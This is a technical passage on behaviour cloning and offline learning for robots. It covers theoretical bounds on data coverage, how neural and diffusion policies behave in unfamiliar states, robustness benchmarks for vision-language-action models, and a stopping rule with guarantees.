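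In a task with several steps, the learner applies the penalty at every step and works backwards from later rewards. An action that leads to poorly covered states then scores poorly, even if the data contain many examples of the action itself. Unlike a fallback rule, pessimism helps before the robot reaches an uncovered state, while it can still take a route that the data cover. Once the office robot has the cart in front of it, no action has any data, so the scores are tied and pessimism gives no better basis for choosing than any other method.

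Whether pessimism beats imitation depends on how often the recorded policy chose the best action. In a problem with a single decision, a concentrability coefficient of 1.5 means that the policy chose the best action with probability at least two thirds. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that imitating the most frequent action then picks a wrong action in at most 0.3% of datasets with 100 observations, and that this bound falls exponentially with the number of observations, N. The error bound for pessimism shrinks only as 1/√N. Once the coefficient exceeds 2, the most frequent action may be a bad one, and pessimism is the better choice. No single setting of the pessimism penalty is optimal in both cases.

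If the learner makes one decision in each of S ≥ 2 situations, pessimism adapts by itself. With C for the coefficient, its loss is at most of order

√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N,

up to logarithms, and no method can do better in the worst case. The second term is the missing mass again, because the penalty can't tell the learner what to do in a situation where the best action never appears. With 50 situations and 10,000 observations, and leaving out constants, the formula gives 0.005 for perfect data and 0.027 for C = 1.1. For longer tasks with data from the expert, their guarantee for pessimism has the same S/N rate as cloning but grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon instead of the square.

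*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) makes the comparison more precise for tasks where the total reward is at most 1, such as those that end in success or failure. The bound is of order (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N for cloning with the uniform fallback, and √(CSH/N) + CSH/N for a pessimistic method. The table lists both bounds, without constants and logarithms, for 50 states, an effective horizon of 20 and a million recorded steps.

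| Coefficient C | Cloning | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.033 |

These are upper bounds, so actual losses may be much smaller. But they show why pessimism has an advantage even when the data are only slightly imperfect, because a policy that copies a flawed demonstrator keeps the flaws however many recordings it learns from.

With perfect data, the general bounds favour cloning. Kumar and colleagues argue that pessimistic offline reinforcement learning can still do better if the task has few critical states, where the robot must act exactly as the expert does. It can use rewards to learn that most deviations do no harm, while cloning treats them all as errors. On long tasks, it can even do better with enough noisy data than cloning does with the same amount of expert data. The researchers tested these predictions in grid worlds,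 robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, and found that carefully tuned offline reinforcement learning could significantly outperform cloning when rewards were sparse or the data noisy. Earlier experiments by other groups had mixed results, several favouring cloning, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that differences in tuning are part of the reason.

### Charging for the chance of leaving the data

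A concentrability coefficient is infinite if a policy has any chance of reaching a state missing from the data. A guarantee based on the coefficient is then useless, even if the policy is nearly perfect. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proves a bound that avoids this problem. The bound is for an agent that plans rather than imitates. The agent learns to predict how its environment responds, then chooses a policy based on predicted return.

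The bound lets the analyst choose a limit c on the coverage ratio. A branch, meaning a history of events together with the next action, counts as poorly covered if the policy reaches it more than c times as often as the data do. Let δ be the probability that an episode enters such a branch at all, and let η measure the prediction error on the training distribution, in bits per episode. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the predicted return of the policy differs from the true one by at most

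δ + √(0.35cη).

Suppose a policy enters a branch missing from the data in 2% of episodes. In another 10%, it enters a second branch, which is 25 times as common under the policy as in the data. The rest is well covered. With c = 25, only the first branch counts as poorly covered, so δ is 0.02. With c = 1, both branches count, so δ is 0.12.

| Prediction error η | Bound with c = 25 | Bound with c = 1 |
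|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The policy should rely on the predictor in the rarer branch if the predictor is accurate enough, and otherwise accept a low return there.

The bound adds one penalty for each episode that leaves the covered region, however long the episode stays outside. The guarantee for MIMIC-EMP uses the same idea. Suwandi shows that neither term can be dropped. However, δ depends on the true environment, and a finite dataset may not be enough to estimate it.

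A small δ for the chosen policy also doesn't show that the policy is good. In one of Suwandi's examples, the data contain only a safe action that succeeds half the time. The untried alternative would succeed nine times out of ten, but the learned model predicts that it would succeed only one time in ten. The agent therefore chooses the safe action and predicts its own results perfectly, but loses an average of 0.4 in return per episode. Pessimism loses return in the same way, because it avoids untried actions whether they are good or bad.

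### Training against the worst plausible mix of states

Extra recordings can help imitation even if they contain no rewards, because they show where actions lead. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) mentions two methods, MILO and DemoDICE, that add supplementary data such as suboptimal demonstrations. Chang, Uehara and colleagues designed MILO in 2021 for data with partial coverage. The 2024 paper's own method, DrilDICE, uses only the expert's demonstrations.

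DrilDICE addresses data in which every action is the expert's but the states don't appear in the proportions the expert visits them, for example because a camera recorded more often in one room than in another. Cloning then gives too much weight to the overrepresented room. Since the true proportions are unknown, DrilDICE considers a set of possible ones and trains the policy for those on which it does worst.

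If the set contains every conceivable mix of states, the worst mix puts all its weight on the single state where the policy does worst, and training ignores every other state. DrilDICE therefore allows only mixes that some policy could produce. For instance, a robot can't spend half its time in a room without passing through the door. A penalty also keeps the mix close to the data. The method alternates between finding the worst mix for the current policy and retraining the policy with the recorded states weighted to match that mix.

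Seo and colleagues first tested DrilDICE in a grid of four rooms, using policies too simple to fit every state. In each of eight tests, they resampled the expert data so that one room or one action made up 40% of it. When they raised one room's share from 8.9% to 40%, cloning scored 88.5 overall and 55.3 on its worst quarter of episodes, on a scale where the expert scores 100. DrilDICE scored 95.0 overall and 80.2 on its worst quarter. But a control that trained for the most favourable mix of data instead of the worst scored 94.2 and 76.8, so most of the gain in this test can't come from training for the worst mix.

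The control did badly on the harder tests, which used three simulated walking and running robots. With data rebalanced by state or action, DrilDICE had the highest average score in 17 of 18 settings, although each average came from only five training runs. For the two-legged walker with evenly split states, DrilDICE scored 73.7, compared with 22.9 for cloning and 8.1 for the control. A robust method scored 45.1 when it allowed mixes that no policy could produce, which suggests that excluding such mixes helps.

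Another set of tests kept only some time steps of each demonstration, and DrilDICE came first in 11 of 12 settings. On the running robot, DrilDICE scored 77.1 and cloning scored 72.7 when the data came mostly from early steps. When the data came mostly from late steps, the scores fell to 5.7 and 2.4. DrilDICE can give more weight to rare states but not to states missing from the data, and a robot trained on very little data from the start of the task may never reach the part it has learned.

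## What policies that generalise do in unfamiliar states

Unlike a lookup table, a neural network applies the same weights to every input, so training it on recorded states also changes its actions in other states. If the network learns a pattern in the expert's behaviour, it may act correctly in states that no demonstration contains. Otherwise it still outputs an action, and researchers have identified several typical default behaviours.

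### Counting policies instead of states

Suppose the office corridor were 100 squares long and the cart could stand on any of them. A lookup table would need a recording of the cart on every square. But if the designer knows that the expert follows one of three rules when blocked, one recording with the cart on any square is enough to identify the rule and apply it to the other squares. The three rules are: go round by the north aisle, go round by the south aisle, or push.

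The set of policies a learner may choose from is its *policy class*. Foster and colleagues show that the size of the class can replace the number of states in the guarantee for behaviour cloning. The argument is short if all the policies are deterministic. Take one policy, and let p be the probability that an episode driven by the expert contains at least one state where this policy would act differently. All N recordings match the policy with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). Write |Π| for the number of policies in the class. If p is larger than ln(|Π|/δ)/N, the policy matches every recording with probability below δ/|Π|, so the chance that any policy this bad matches them all is below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner that picks a matching policy therefore departs from the expert in at most a share ln(|Π|/δ)/N of episodes. Each of these episodes loses at most H,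 so the suboptimality is at most

H ln(|Π|/δ)/N.

Foster and colleagues' own bound is 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/N, where R is the maximum total reward in an episode. It is larger because it also covers policy classes that include randomised policies, trained with the usual logarithmic loss. The horizon affects both bounds only through the maximum total reward, because the argument depends on whether an episode contains an error, not on how many of its steps do.

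The table applies the simpler bound to 51 states, four actions, 20 steps and 10,000 recordings, with δ = 5%.

| Policy class | ln of its size | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A separate table for each time step | 1,414 | 2.8 |
| One table for all time steps | 71 | 0.15 |
| A million rules | 14 | 0.034 |
| Two rules | 0.7 | 0.007 |

With a separate table for each step, there are A to the power SH policies, so the bound is about H²S ln A/N. This matches the rate of the tabular lower bound, apart from the factor ln A. Sharing one table across all steps reduces the number of policies to A to the power S, which reduces the bound by a factor of H. This smaller bound does not contradict the lower bound, because the hard environment draws the right action separately for every step, and a shared table cannot represent an expert who follows it.

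The guarantee assumes *realizability*, meaning that the class contains the expert. If the office robot could choose only among policies that always drive in one direction, the best of them would get stuck behind every cart, however many recordings the robot learned from. The designer can't always detect this from the data, since "always east" perfectly matches ten recordings without a cart. A small class doesn't remove a sampling gap either. If no recording contains a cart, all three rules for dealing with one still match the data, and the learner may pick the one that pushes it.

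Foster and colleagues prove that, even with only two candidate policies, every learner loses on the order of H/N in some environment. This holds even if the learner knows the transitions, can question the expert while acting, and loses at most one unit of reward from a wrong action that the expert corrects at once. For experts who randomise, the guarantee weakens to order H√(ln|Π|/N). The faster rate given earlier for such experts, SH² ln N/N, bounds the average loss over datasets, whereas this guarantee must hold for nearly every dataset.

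Experiments agreed with the theory about the effect of episode length. Foster and colleagues cloned experts for a simulated two-legged walker and for an Atari game, using episodes of different lengths and scaling the rewards so that the total did not depend on the length. For a given number of recordings, longer episodes did not increase the loss of return, and in the Atari game they slightly reduced it.

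### When actions are continuous

The counting argument relies on the policy taking exactly the expert's action, but a policy that controls a robot arm with continuous motor commands almost never does. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) analyse the common remedy of rounding each command to one of finitely many values. The number of recordings needed is then of the same order as before, but more data does not remove the rounding error, which can build up over an episode.

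Their guarantee therefore needs two further assumptions. The first is that the system is stable, so the effect of a small deviation fades. If each step shifts the arm by 1 mm and 90% of any shift carries over to the next step, the total never exceeds 10 mm. If shifts instead grew by 10% a step, a single 1 mm shift would reach 117 mm after 50 steps. The second assumption is that each action has similar probabilities in similar states. Cao and Xie show that limiting how fast the action itself changes with the state isn't enough, because errors can still grow exponentially.

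Bounds based on counting policies are not useful for large networks. For a network with 100 million parameters of 32 bits each, ln|Π| is about 2.2 billion, so the bound is vacuous until there are at least that many recordings. Foster and colleagues also give bounds for infinite classes, including one for policies with d linear weights, where the loss is of order Rd/N up to logarithmic factors. But robots often learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations with networks this large, so researchers have had to test the networks to find out what they do in unfamiliar states.

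### Drifting towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs tended to drift towards one constant, close to the best prediction it could make without using the input. Many researchers had expected networks to behave erratically on such inputs.

They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and two families of networks. To measure how much a test set differed from the training data, they trained a small model to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the predictions were to the constant. There were exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

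Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. After training, the weights respond mainly to the directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly in other directions, which the weights mostly suppress, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. By the last layers, the biases, which are the same for every input, dominate. When the researchers computed the output from the biases alone, starting at a late layer, it nearly equalled the best constant prediction.

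That constant depends on the loss. Under the logarithmic loss, it is the overall frequency of each action in the training data, which can be very different from the uniform fallback. Suppose one of the ten office recordings contains the cart. The expert then drives east in 98 of the 100 recorded steps, north in one and south in one.

| Action | Overall frequency | Uniform fallback |
|---|---|---|
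| East | 98% | 25% |
| North | 1% | 25% |
| South | 1% | 25% |
| West | 0% | 25% |

Repeating the usual action is sensible on a long empty road, but it is worse than choosing an action uniformly at random in states where the expert would have done something else. An unvisited state with an obstacle is likely to be one of these states.

The constant prediction that minimises squared error is the average action. If half the demonstrations steer 20 degrees left round an obstacle and half steer 20 degrees right, the average is straight ahead, which no demonstrator chose.

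These experiments tested predictions of labels and numbers, not robot control. They also found that outputs move toward a default only gradually as inputs become stranger, and an image of an ordinary corridor with a cart in it is not very strange. A network may process such an image as a familiar scene and confidently output a wrong action instead of anything close to the default.

### Extending the last straight line

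Other networks don't settle at a constant. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains when their outputs keep growing. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so the linear function that applies at the border of the data continues for ever.

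Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3. The slope at x = 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27, while the true value is 36, and the error grows without limit as x increases. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) also shows mathematically that networks with this kind of unit converge to a constant.

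In 14 of 15 trained networks using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the output grew on both sides. A single GELU unit levels off on one side, but these networks contained units facing in both directions. At x = 200, one of them returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

Linear continuation is exactly right if the true rule is piecewise linear and the data include every bend. For example, a ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x, with data on both sides of zero, extrapolates it almost without error.

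Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and those of Kang and colleagues to the type of network. Outputs that are probabilities can't grow without limit, layers that rescale their signals restrict growth, and with high-dimensional inputs the signal tends to fade. Without these features, a network that turns a few numbers into an unbounded output can produce larger and larger values. By this account, a simple controller that maps joint angles to motor torques may issue ever larger commands as the arm moves away from its training data, until it reaches the motors' limits. A policy that works from camera images is more likely to settle on a constant output. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant output more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a runaway one.

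### Replaying a demonstration

Diffusion policies, which are popular for robot arms, seem to have a different default behaviour in unfamiliar states. Such a policy generates a short sequence of movements by starting from random numbers and repeatedly removing noise from them, guided by the current camera images. Engineers usually train it until it fits the demonstrations closely but predicts held-out ones poorly. These policies work well on robots, even though this pattern is a sign of a bad model in most of machine learning.

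In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed that diffusion policies memorise, finding the training image most like the current one and repeating the movements recorded with it. To test this, they trained a policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each of 30 evenly spaced positions, and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. One camera filmed the scene and another was mounted on the robot's wrist.

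To measure copying, they defined a similarity score. Let d be the average distance between the robot's movement and the closest recorded one, and D the distance between that recording and the second closest. The score is

1 − d/D.

If the robot stays within 1 cm of a recording and the second recording is 10 cm from the first, the score is 0.9. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. The score measures only copying, so a robot that perfectly repeats the wrong movement also scores 1.

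The researchers then placed the cup between training positions, slid it through the empty square, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, and added unfamiliar objects and shadows. In the strangest tests, they left the cup at a training position and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. In every case the policy reproduced one of the recorded movements almost exactly. When the cup was between training positions, it repeated the movement for one of the four nearest. A policy that had learned how movements depend on the cup's position should have blended recordings for the in-between positions and become erratic with the animal pictures.

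When shown unfamiliar images, the policy mostly fell back on the same one or two recordings. Nobody chose this fallback rule, and it differs from both the uniform rule and the average action. A robot that follows it moves smoothly and competently, but perhaps towards a place where there is no cup.

### A policy that really is a lookup table

If a diffusion policy only retrieves recordings, a much simpler retrieval program should do as well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). An encoder network converts each recorded pair of camera images, and optionally the gripper's position, into a short list of numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to altered versions of the same moment and dissimilar numbers to different moments. When the robot runs, ALT encodes the current images, finds the most similar stored entry and plays back the movements that followed it.

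ALT and the diffusion policy both completed the grasp in all the familiar cases. ALT chose a movement in about 9 milliseconds and took up 45.5 megabytes, while the diffusion policy needed 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes. A program that compared raw pixels found the right recording every time in a retrieval test, but completed only 63.3% of grasps on the robot. This suggests that how a program measures similarity matters as much as the choice to use retrieval.

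ALT also uses the similarity to detect unfamiliar scenes. If the best stored match falls below a threshold, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar, and the designer can decide what the robot should do. In a test on seven scenes with distractors, the version without the gripper's position flagged all of them at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.75 it flagged two and retrieved the right movement in the other five. The diffusion policy also produced the right movement in five scenes, but gave no warning in the two where it was wrong.

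These results come from a single task with 30 demonstrations. He et al. say that they don't know whether the results hold for larger datasets, and that ALT's threshold and training settings needed careful tuning.

### How far the memorisation account reaches

In theory, a sufficiently flexible diffusion model that minimises its training loss exactly will memorise, generating only stored examples when given a training input again. This does not determine what it generates for inputs between the training inputs, or what happens when training stops short of the exact minimum. *PAC-DP* (2026), which proposes a training penalty to improve generalisation, describes memorisation in diffusion policies as still little understood.

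Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, studied the question using an artificial task with known correct answers. Each observation has 16 numbers, only one of which matters, and there are always four equally good ranges for the main action. They trained policies on 1,000 recorded actions and counted how often an output was very close to one of them.

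At observations from the training set, the output was usually a copy of a recorded action. Copying became less common further away, so the lookup-table account is less accurate there. There, the policy trained on one action per observation still gave nearly the same action every time it saw a given observation, so it missed the other three ranges, but that action was no longer an exact copy. With 100,000 recorded actions, the same kind of policy hardly copied at all and matched the demonstrator closely. Whether a diffusion policy memorises therefore depends on how densely the data cover the observations. Chew Chia and colleagues put typical robot datasets at or near densities where such policies memorise.

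They also got more variety from a fixed amount of data by asking the demonstrator for several actions from the same observation. With 10 or 100 actions per observation, the policies covered far more of the four ranges at training observations. These policies kept an advantage at new observations, though the four ranges became less distinct with distance from the training observations.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) dispute the lookup-table view in *Much Ado About Noising*, though they accept that it may hold for simple tasks such as moving a can. In their tests on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that needs precise insertion, a policy that blends the actions of the five nearest recorded states succeeded at most 12% of the time. Policies based on flow, a close relative of diffusion, averaged 78%, and networks trained to predict the action directly averaged 58%.

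This rules out one kind of lookup table but doesn't test ALT's, which learns its own measure of similarity and plays back a single recording instead of a blend. Still, the gap is large enough to make pure copying an unlikely explanation for success at precise tasks.

Pan and colleagues offer another explanation, based on behaviour in unfamiliar states. They disturbed the expert's movements to push the robot slightly off course, then compared each policy's action with the expert's actions in the nearest recorded states. They measured how much of the policy's action could not be built by combining those expert actions. This part was smaller for flow policies than for policies that predict actions directly. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, for example, a flow policy with more refinement steps was more likely to go round the block than one with few steps, which ran into it.

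Accuracy on held-out expert data did not show this difference. With one network design, increasing the number of refinement steps from one to nine raised success on Tool-Hang from 6% to 68%, while the error on held-out data fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. A designer who looks only at prediction error in the expert's states can therefore miss most of what determines success.

The benefit comes from refining the action in steps, with a training target for each step and some noise added during training, and does not depend on producing varied actions. Pan and colleagues built a policy that computes its action in two steps, without randomness at run time, and it performed about as well as the flow policies. They report that no known mechanism explains why this combination keeps actions closer to the expert's.

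### Using the demonstrations at run time

A *retrieval policy* stores the demonstrations and searches them as it runs, rather than relying on a network to generalise well from training. The simplest version copies the nearest recording, so its error grows with the difference between the recorded situation and the current one. Two methods from 2026 correct for this difference.

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that finds several recorded states close to the current one. For each recorded state, a network receives that state, the expert's action there and how the current state differs from it, and outputs an action. The policy averages these actions. If a cup is 2 cm to the right of where it stood in a recorded state, the network can learn to shift the recorded grasp 2 cm to the right.

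Averaging over neighbours also makes the policy smoother, because two nearby states share most of their neighbours and so get similar actions. An ordinary cloned network lacks this constraint, so its actions can change abruptly between training states. Without extra data, Pfeifer and colleagues report results 15% to 46% better than standard behaviour cloning in simulated walking and manipulation tasks, with camera images as well as exact states.

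*Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Behavior Predictive Control, a method that avoids most of the training. It looks for a weighted combination of recorded histories that reproduces what the robot has just observed and done, then applies the same weights to the actions that followed in the recordings. The weights add up to 1 but may be negative, so the method can extrapolate slightly beyond the data.

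Suppose the expert moved the arm 30 cm for a cup at position 10 and 50 cm for a cup at position 20.

| Cup position | Weights | Movement | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 46 cm | 1 |
| 24 | −0.4 and 1.4 | 58 cm | 1.8 |
| 100 | −8 and 9 | 210 cm | 17 |

A plain average of the two recordings would give 40 cm every time. The weighted answers are exact if the right movement changes linearly with position. If the relationship is curved, the error bound grows with the sum of the absolute weights and with the square of the distance to the recordings, so the answer in the last row would be nearly useless. The full method limits large weights and adds a correction for curvature, which it also fits to the recorded data.

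Adang and colleagues report that the method was competitive with π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, and better in some cases. Preparing it took seconds, whereas training a network takes hours. It also shows which recordings an action came from, so a designer can delete a bad demonstration and refit the policy quickly. The analysis assumes that recent history determines the expert's next action, but Adang and colleagues note that even then, the stored recordings may not cover every history the robot will encounter. Where no recording is close, the blended action has no more support from the data than a network's prediction would.

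### Moved objects and changed scenes

The largest robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them on data from many tasks and robots, usually starting from a network already trained on images and text from the internet. If broad training makes up for states missing from the demonstrations, these models should still work after small changes to a familiar scene.

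Most developers test these policies on the four task suites of the simulator Libero, where success rates are now well above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) modified these tasks by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. When objects moved or the task changed slightly, the success rates of models that had scored above 90% fell steeply. On one suite with moved objects, the models OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

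The benchmark's public leaderboard had changed little by November 2026. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, π0 and two other models scored zero on almost every test with changed positions or tasks, and that π0.5, the best of the models it lists, averaged 11% on these tests. It attributes the failures to the models replaying recorded trajectories, which would be the same behaviour He and colleagues saw with the cup, but in much larger models. The scores alone can't prove this, since a robot can fail to reach a moved object for many reasons.

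A second benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), applies seven kinds of change to 10,030 task variants. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) collects the scores of several models, and the table gives the success rates (%) of three, from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | LaST₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 56.4 | 80.2 |
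| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 36.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 86.5 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| Sensor noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 77.5 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| All variants | 15.6 | 69.6 | 73.2 |

A policy that replays a recording can still succeed under new lighting or against a new background, because the correct movement stays the same. A new starting pose requires a different path, and the two later models then succeed only about a third of the time. This pattern fits the memorisation account imperfectly, because OpenVLA also fails under new lighting and the later models handle most changes of layout.

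The best results in late 2026 are much higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% over all variants, compared with 85.7% for π0.5, and 98.2% on the unchanged tasks. It reaches 96.2% with new starting poses, so the weakness in the table is not inherent to learned policies. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult for it.

π0.5's score depends heavily on which changes are tested. Its 85.7% total on LIBERO-Plus includes many variants in which the old movement still works. Its 11% on part of the other benchmark comes only from tests with changed positions or tasks, where that movement often fails. A policy can therefore have a high overall robustness score and still fail almost completely in one kind of unfamiliar state.

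Other models give similar results. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that separates what to handle from how to move. The model's success rate fell little with new backgrounds or sensor noise, but it fell by 21.3 points, to 67.3%, when the layout changed. The paper attributes this drop to the model's limited ability to adapt its movements to object positions outside the training data. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) found that performance also depends on the task. Under the same kinds of change, its model's success rate fell by 14.9 points on tasks that vary the object and by 23.0 points, from 98.0% to 75.0%, on tasks that vary the goal.

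The same paper reports that, for six of the benchmark's seven kinds of change, the instruction given to the model ends in a label for the variant, such as "table 1". Some of the measured losses could therefore come from the odd wording rather than the changed scene. The protocol also allows only one attempt per variant, so the totals are more reliable than the result for any single task.

*RageVLA* addresses the problem by changing the training data. In LIBERO's original demonstrations, each object has its usual place, so a policy can succeed by learning where to reach without learning to locate the object. The method puts every object and fixture at a random position and angle, moves tasks to other surfaces and rooms, and rewords the instructions, without using any layout from the benchmark. A model with only 0.21 billion parameters trained this way achieved the best LIBERO-PRO results among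 vision-language-action models. Its success declined far more slowly than that of π0.5 as objects moved further from their usual places. In a separate test, the researchers kept the scene the same and changed only the object positions reported to the policy. The robot's behaviour changed with the reported positions, which shows that the policy uses them and does not simply replay a trajectory.

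## Stopping, or asking the expert

Every policy described so far produces an action in every state, even unfamiliar ones. A designer can also let the robot stop, which is called *abstention*, or let it ask the expert. Both options need a rule for when the data no longer support an action. The similarity threshold in the lookup-table policy for the cup task was one such rule, but it had no guarantee. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a rule with a guarantee.

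### Actions from one environment, states from another

Goel and colleagues consider a policy that learns in one environment and then runs in another, where the same actions may have different effects. The learner has ordinary demonstrations, with states and actions, from the training environment, but only the same expert's states from the test environment. One of their examples is a carmaker with full driving data from its own fleet but only dashcam footage from a new city, which shows where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel.

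The learner has to return a policy and a stopping rule that meet two requirements for a chosen tolerance ε.

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, the policy stops early in at most a share ε of episodes.
- **Soundness:** in the test environment, its expected cost before stopping is at most ε above what the expert would incur under the same stopping rule.

A policy that stops immediately is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but possibly dangerous. A policy needs the option to stop because the expert may visit entirely different states in the two environments, in which case even unlimited training data would not show the right actions.

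### Stopping at the first disagreement

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts from all the policies in the class that match every training demonstration. It chooses one of them as the base policy, which controls the robot, and a few others as *validators*. The robot stops just before the first action where any validator would choose a different action from the base policy.

Suppose the ten office recordings contain no cart and the class has only two policies. One always drives east, and the other drives east unless a cart blocks the corridor, in which case it takes the north aisle. Both match the recordings. The company now wants to use the robot on another floor with the same layout, where a cart appears in half of all runs.

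Suppose "always east" is the base policy and the other policy is the validator. Without a cart, they agree at every step and the robot delivers its parcel. With a cart, they disagree on the second square, so the robot stops there instead of pushing. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would do, so it loses nothing on the soundness measure. On the original floor, it stops in one run in twenty.

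The robot would stop in the same place if the two policies swapped roles, although the base policy would then be right. Disagreement shows only that the recordings don't determine which action to take. One recording with the cart would rule out "always east", and the robot would then have no reason to stop.

### Why a few validators are enough

Using every matching policy as a validator would be safe, but with a large class the robot would stop too often. If the class contains all lookup tables, for example, then in every unvisited state some matching policy disagrees with the base policy. A small set of validators stops the robot less often, but it must still stop the robot before the base policy departs from the expert, and the learner doesn't know which matching policy is the expert's.

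Goel and colleagues solve this with a symmetry argument that treats K validators and the expert's policy as random draws from the same distribution. On any trajectory, each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy. The chance that the expert disagrees before any validator does is therefore at most 1/(K + 1), or 10% with nine validators.

Since the argument works for an expert drawn from any distribution, the minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that a single random way of choosing validators works against every possible expert. This includes the real expert, who is not drawn at random. Finding this way of choosing validators requires the state-only trajectories, because they show where the policies would disagree in the test environment. SeqRejectron does not try to infer the expert's actions from them.

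The number of validators depends on the tolerance and the confidence level, but not on the number of states, actions or steps. For a deterministic expert and N trajectories of each kind, the stopping rate and the extra cost are both at most of order √(ln|Π|/N), up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and the extra cost is a fraction of the maximum cost of an episode. The table applies the theorem, with its constants, to a class of a million policies at 95% confidence.

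| Trajectories of each kind | Stopping rate in training, at most | Extra cost before stopping, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 5.3% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 6.8% |

With 10,000 recordings in an unchanged environment, a cloned policy from this class would depart from the expert in at most 0.17% of episodes. The bounds here are much weaker because they allow any change in the transitions. An earlier lower bound for single predictions shows that the number of demonstrations must grow as 1/ε², so no method can improve on this rate in general.

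### Why separate checks need more data

SeqRejectron extends Rejectron, a 2020 method that decides whether to abstain from a single prediction. If Rejectron were applied separately at each step, the chances of error would add up over the episode. To keep the total below 5% over 20 steps, each step could contribute only 0.25%. The number of trajectories needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a tolerance 20 times smaller requires 400 times as many. Over H steps, separate checks multiply the data requirement by H².

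SeqRejectron avoids this factor by checking whole episodes. An episode goes wrong only if the base policy departs from the expert before any validator disagrees with the base policy. An episode of any length has at most one first departure. As with behaviour cloning, the horizon still matters if the policy has separate parameters for every step.

### Experts who randomise

Two randomised policies can differ a little in every state without any single difference being alarming. For such policies, SeqRejectron adds up the differences along the episode and stops when the total for some validator exceeds a threshold. It measures the difference between two action distributions p and q by the squared Hellinger distance,

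1 − Σ √(p(a)q(a)).

If the base policy goes north half the time and a validator goes north 60% of the time, with both going south otherwise, each step adds 0.005. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot stops at the twentieth such step. If the two policies were certain to take different actions, the first step would add 1 and the robot would stop.

Learning is much slower in this case. Halving the bounds on the stopping rate and the extra cost takes 32 times as many demonstrations and 16 times as many state-only trajectories, compared with four times as many of each for deterministic experts. Some of this slowdown is unavoidable. Goel and colleagues prove that even a one-step task can require on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations, so halving ε takes eight times as many. Whether any method can close the gap between eight and 32 is an open question.

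These guarantees assume that the class contains the expert's policy. For deterministic policies, a modified algorithm works without this assumption, but its bounds include an error that more data can't remove. If the best policy in the class departs from the expert in 1% of episodes, this error is of order √0.01, or 10%.

### What happens after the stop

The soundness requirement doesn't cover what happens after the robot stops. The office robot does no harm by standing in front of a cart, but the parcel doesn't arrive. Its return is as low as if it had kept pushing east, and its suboptimality on the original floor is still 0.2. A car that stops in the fast lane would also be sound by this definition. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the safe stop the designer provides. Goel and colleagues describe a car that pulls over when it meets a blizzard for the first time, but the car must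 be able to pull over on ice.

They also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the robot stops, and the cost is counted over the whole episode. In the office, the operator would take control on the second square and drive round the cart, and the suboptimality would be zero. Their guarantee for this version also limits the risk that the robot hands over in a state from which even the expert can't recover.

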